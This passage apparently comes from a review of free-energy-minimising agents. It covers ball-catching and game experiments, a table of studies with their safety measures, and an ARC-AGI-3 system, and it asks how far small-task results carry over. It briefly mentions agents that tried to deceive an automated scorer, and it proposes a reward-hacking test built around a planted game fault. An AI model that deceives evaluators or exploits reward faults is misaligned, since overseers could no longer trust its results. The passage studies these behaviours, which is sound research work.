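The planner and the preferences were the same in every row. The agent failed because the network misread the pictures, and minimising expected free energy did not correct for that. The agent could not benefit from the uncertainty tracking that Wen relies on, because it was set up to assume its measurements were almost noise-free. When Kaul and colleagues instead gave the agent without images an accurate estimate of the noise, it relied less on poor measurements. In an unfamiliar situation, an agent would have to estimate the noise itself.

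They also demonstrated the information term in one setting, where hidden friction slowed the bat. The agent initially estimated the friction at 0.25, but the true value was 0.35. The bat's movements surprised the agent at first, and its estimate then rose to the true value. This shows that the agent can learn an unknown quantity while playing. But any Bayesian agent revises its beliefs after each observation, so showing that the information term helped would require a comparison with the same agent without it.

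Even this small game needs a lot of computation. With 300 plans of 100 steps, the agent runs its model about 4.5 million times in one attempt, which lasts two and a half seconds. The experiments with images took three days on four graphics processors.

### What the experiments measured

The following table lists the main experiments on agents and controllers that minimise some form of free energy, including several from earlier sections.

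| Study | Task | Compared with | Measures related to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champion and colleagues | Moving shapes to a corner | The same agent maximising reward; DQN, A2C and PPO | None |
| Heins and colleagues | Ten simple video games | BBF and DreamerV3 | Score after objects changed colour or shape |
| Basaran and colleagues | Sharing capacity in a mobile network | Reinforcement learning agents | Robustness to sudden shifts in traffic |
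| Kaul and colleagues | Catching a falling ball | A program that calculates the landing point | Catches with noisy measurements or images |
| Baioumy and colleagues | Moving a robot arm | A redesigned free energy controller | Overshoot after a collision |
| Sawada and colleagues | Redirecting a robot by hand | Other settings of the same robot | Force needed to redirect it |
| Shafiei and colleagues | Driving rovers; walking on four legs | The same agent without the worst-case step; MaxDiff | Collisions and falls with an inaccurate model |
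| Walters and colleagues | Supervising simulated traffic | Traffic without supervision | Crashes |

Several of these studies measured physical safety or performance after a change, and some of the results are useful to engineers. The table includes no tests of reward hacking, side effects on things the goal does not mention, or whether an agent lets people switch it off.

The comparisons also make it hard to attribute the agents' successes to their objective. Champion and colleagues ran the cleanest test, changing only the information term, and the reward maximiser performed better. In the other studies, the agents differ in their models, planning or training as well as in what they optimise. AXIOM, the ball-game agents and the traffic gatekeepers also used objectives very close to reward maximisation.

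### How far the results carry over

Frontier AI systems in 2026 work on much broader problems. *Tycho* (2026) describes a system built on OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games on a 64-by-64 grid. The system must work out each game's rules and aim for itself. One agent plays while another writes a program that predicts how the game will respond, and revises the program when its predictions fail.

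The second agent divides the screen into objects and learns how they behave, much as AXIOM's model does. It expresses what it learns as code that a programmer can read, although the language model that writes the code is still opaque. AXIOM needs fewer resources, since it starts without any training and needs only a small model and 10,000 steps of play.

The gap in capability limits what we can learn about safety from the experiments. An agent that can only slide a bat has no way to deceive an automated scorer, as OpenAI's agents tried to do in the Hugging Face incident, so its good behaviour is little evidence of how a more capable agent with the same objective would behave. Failures at this scale are more informative. The agent that always moved down had a fault in its formula that a larger network would not necessarily fix.

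Researchers could still learn more from small tasks if they gave the agents opportunities to misbehave. The games that Heins and colleagues designed are easy to modify, so an experimenter could add a fault that awards a point whenever the player touches a certain wall, count the intended points separately, and let AXIOM and DreamerV3 play. AXIOM plans to maximise predicted reward, so it should exploit the fault once it has learned to predict the extra points, and it may do so sooner than DreamerV3 because it learns faster. Testing a third agent, with AXIOM's model but a preference prior over the intended score, would show whether changing the objective makes any difference.
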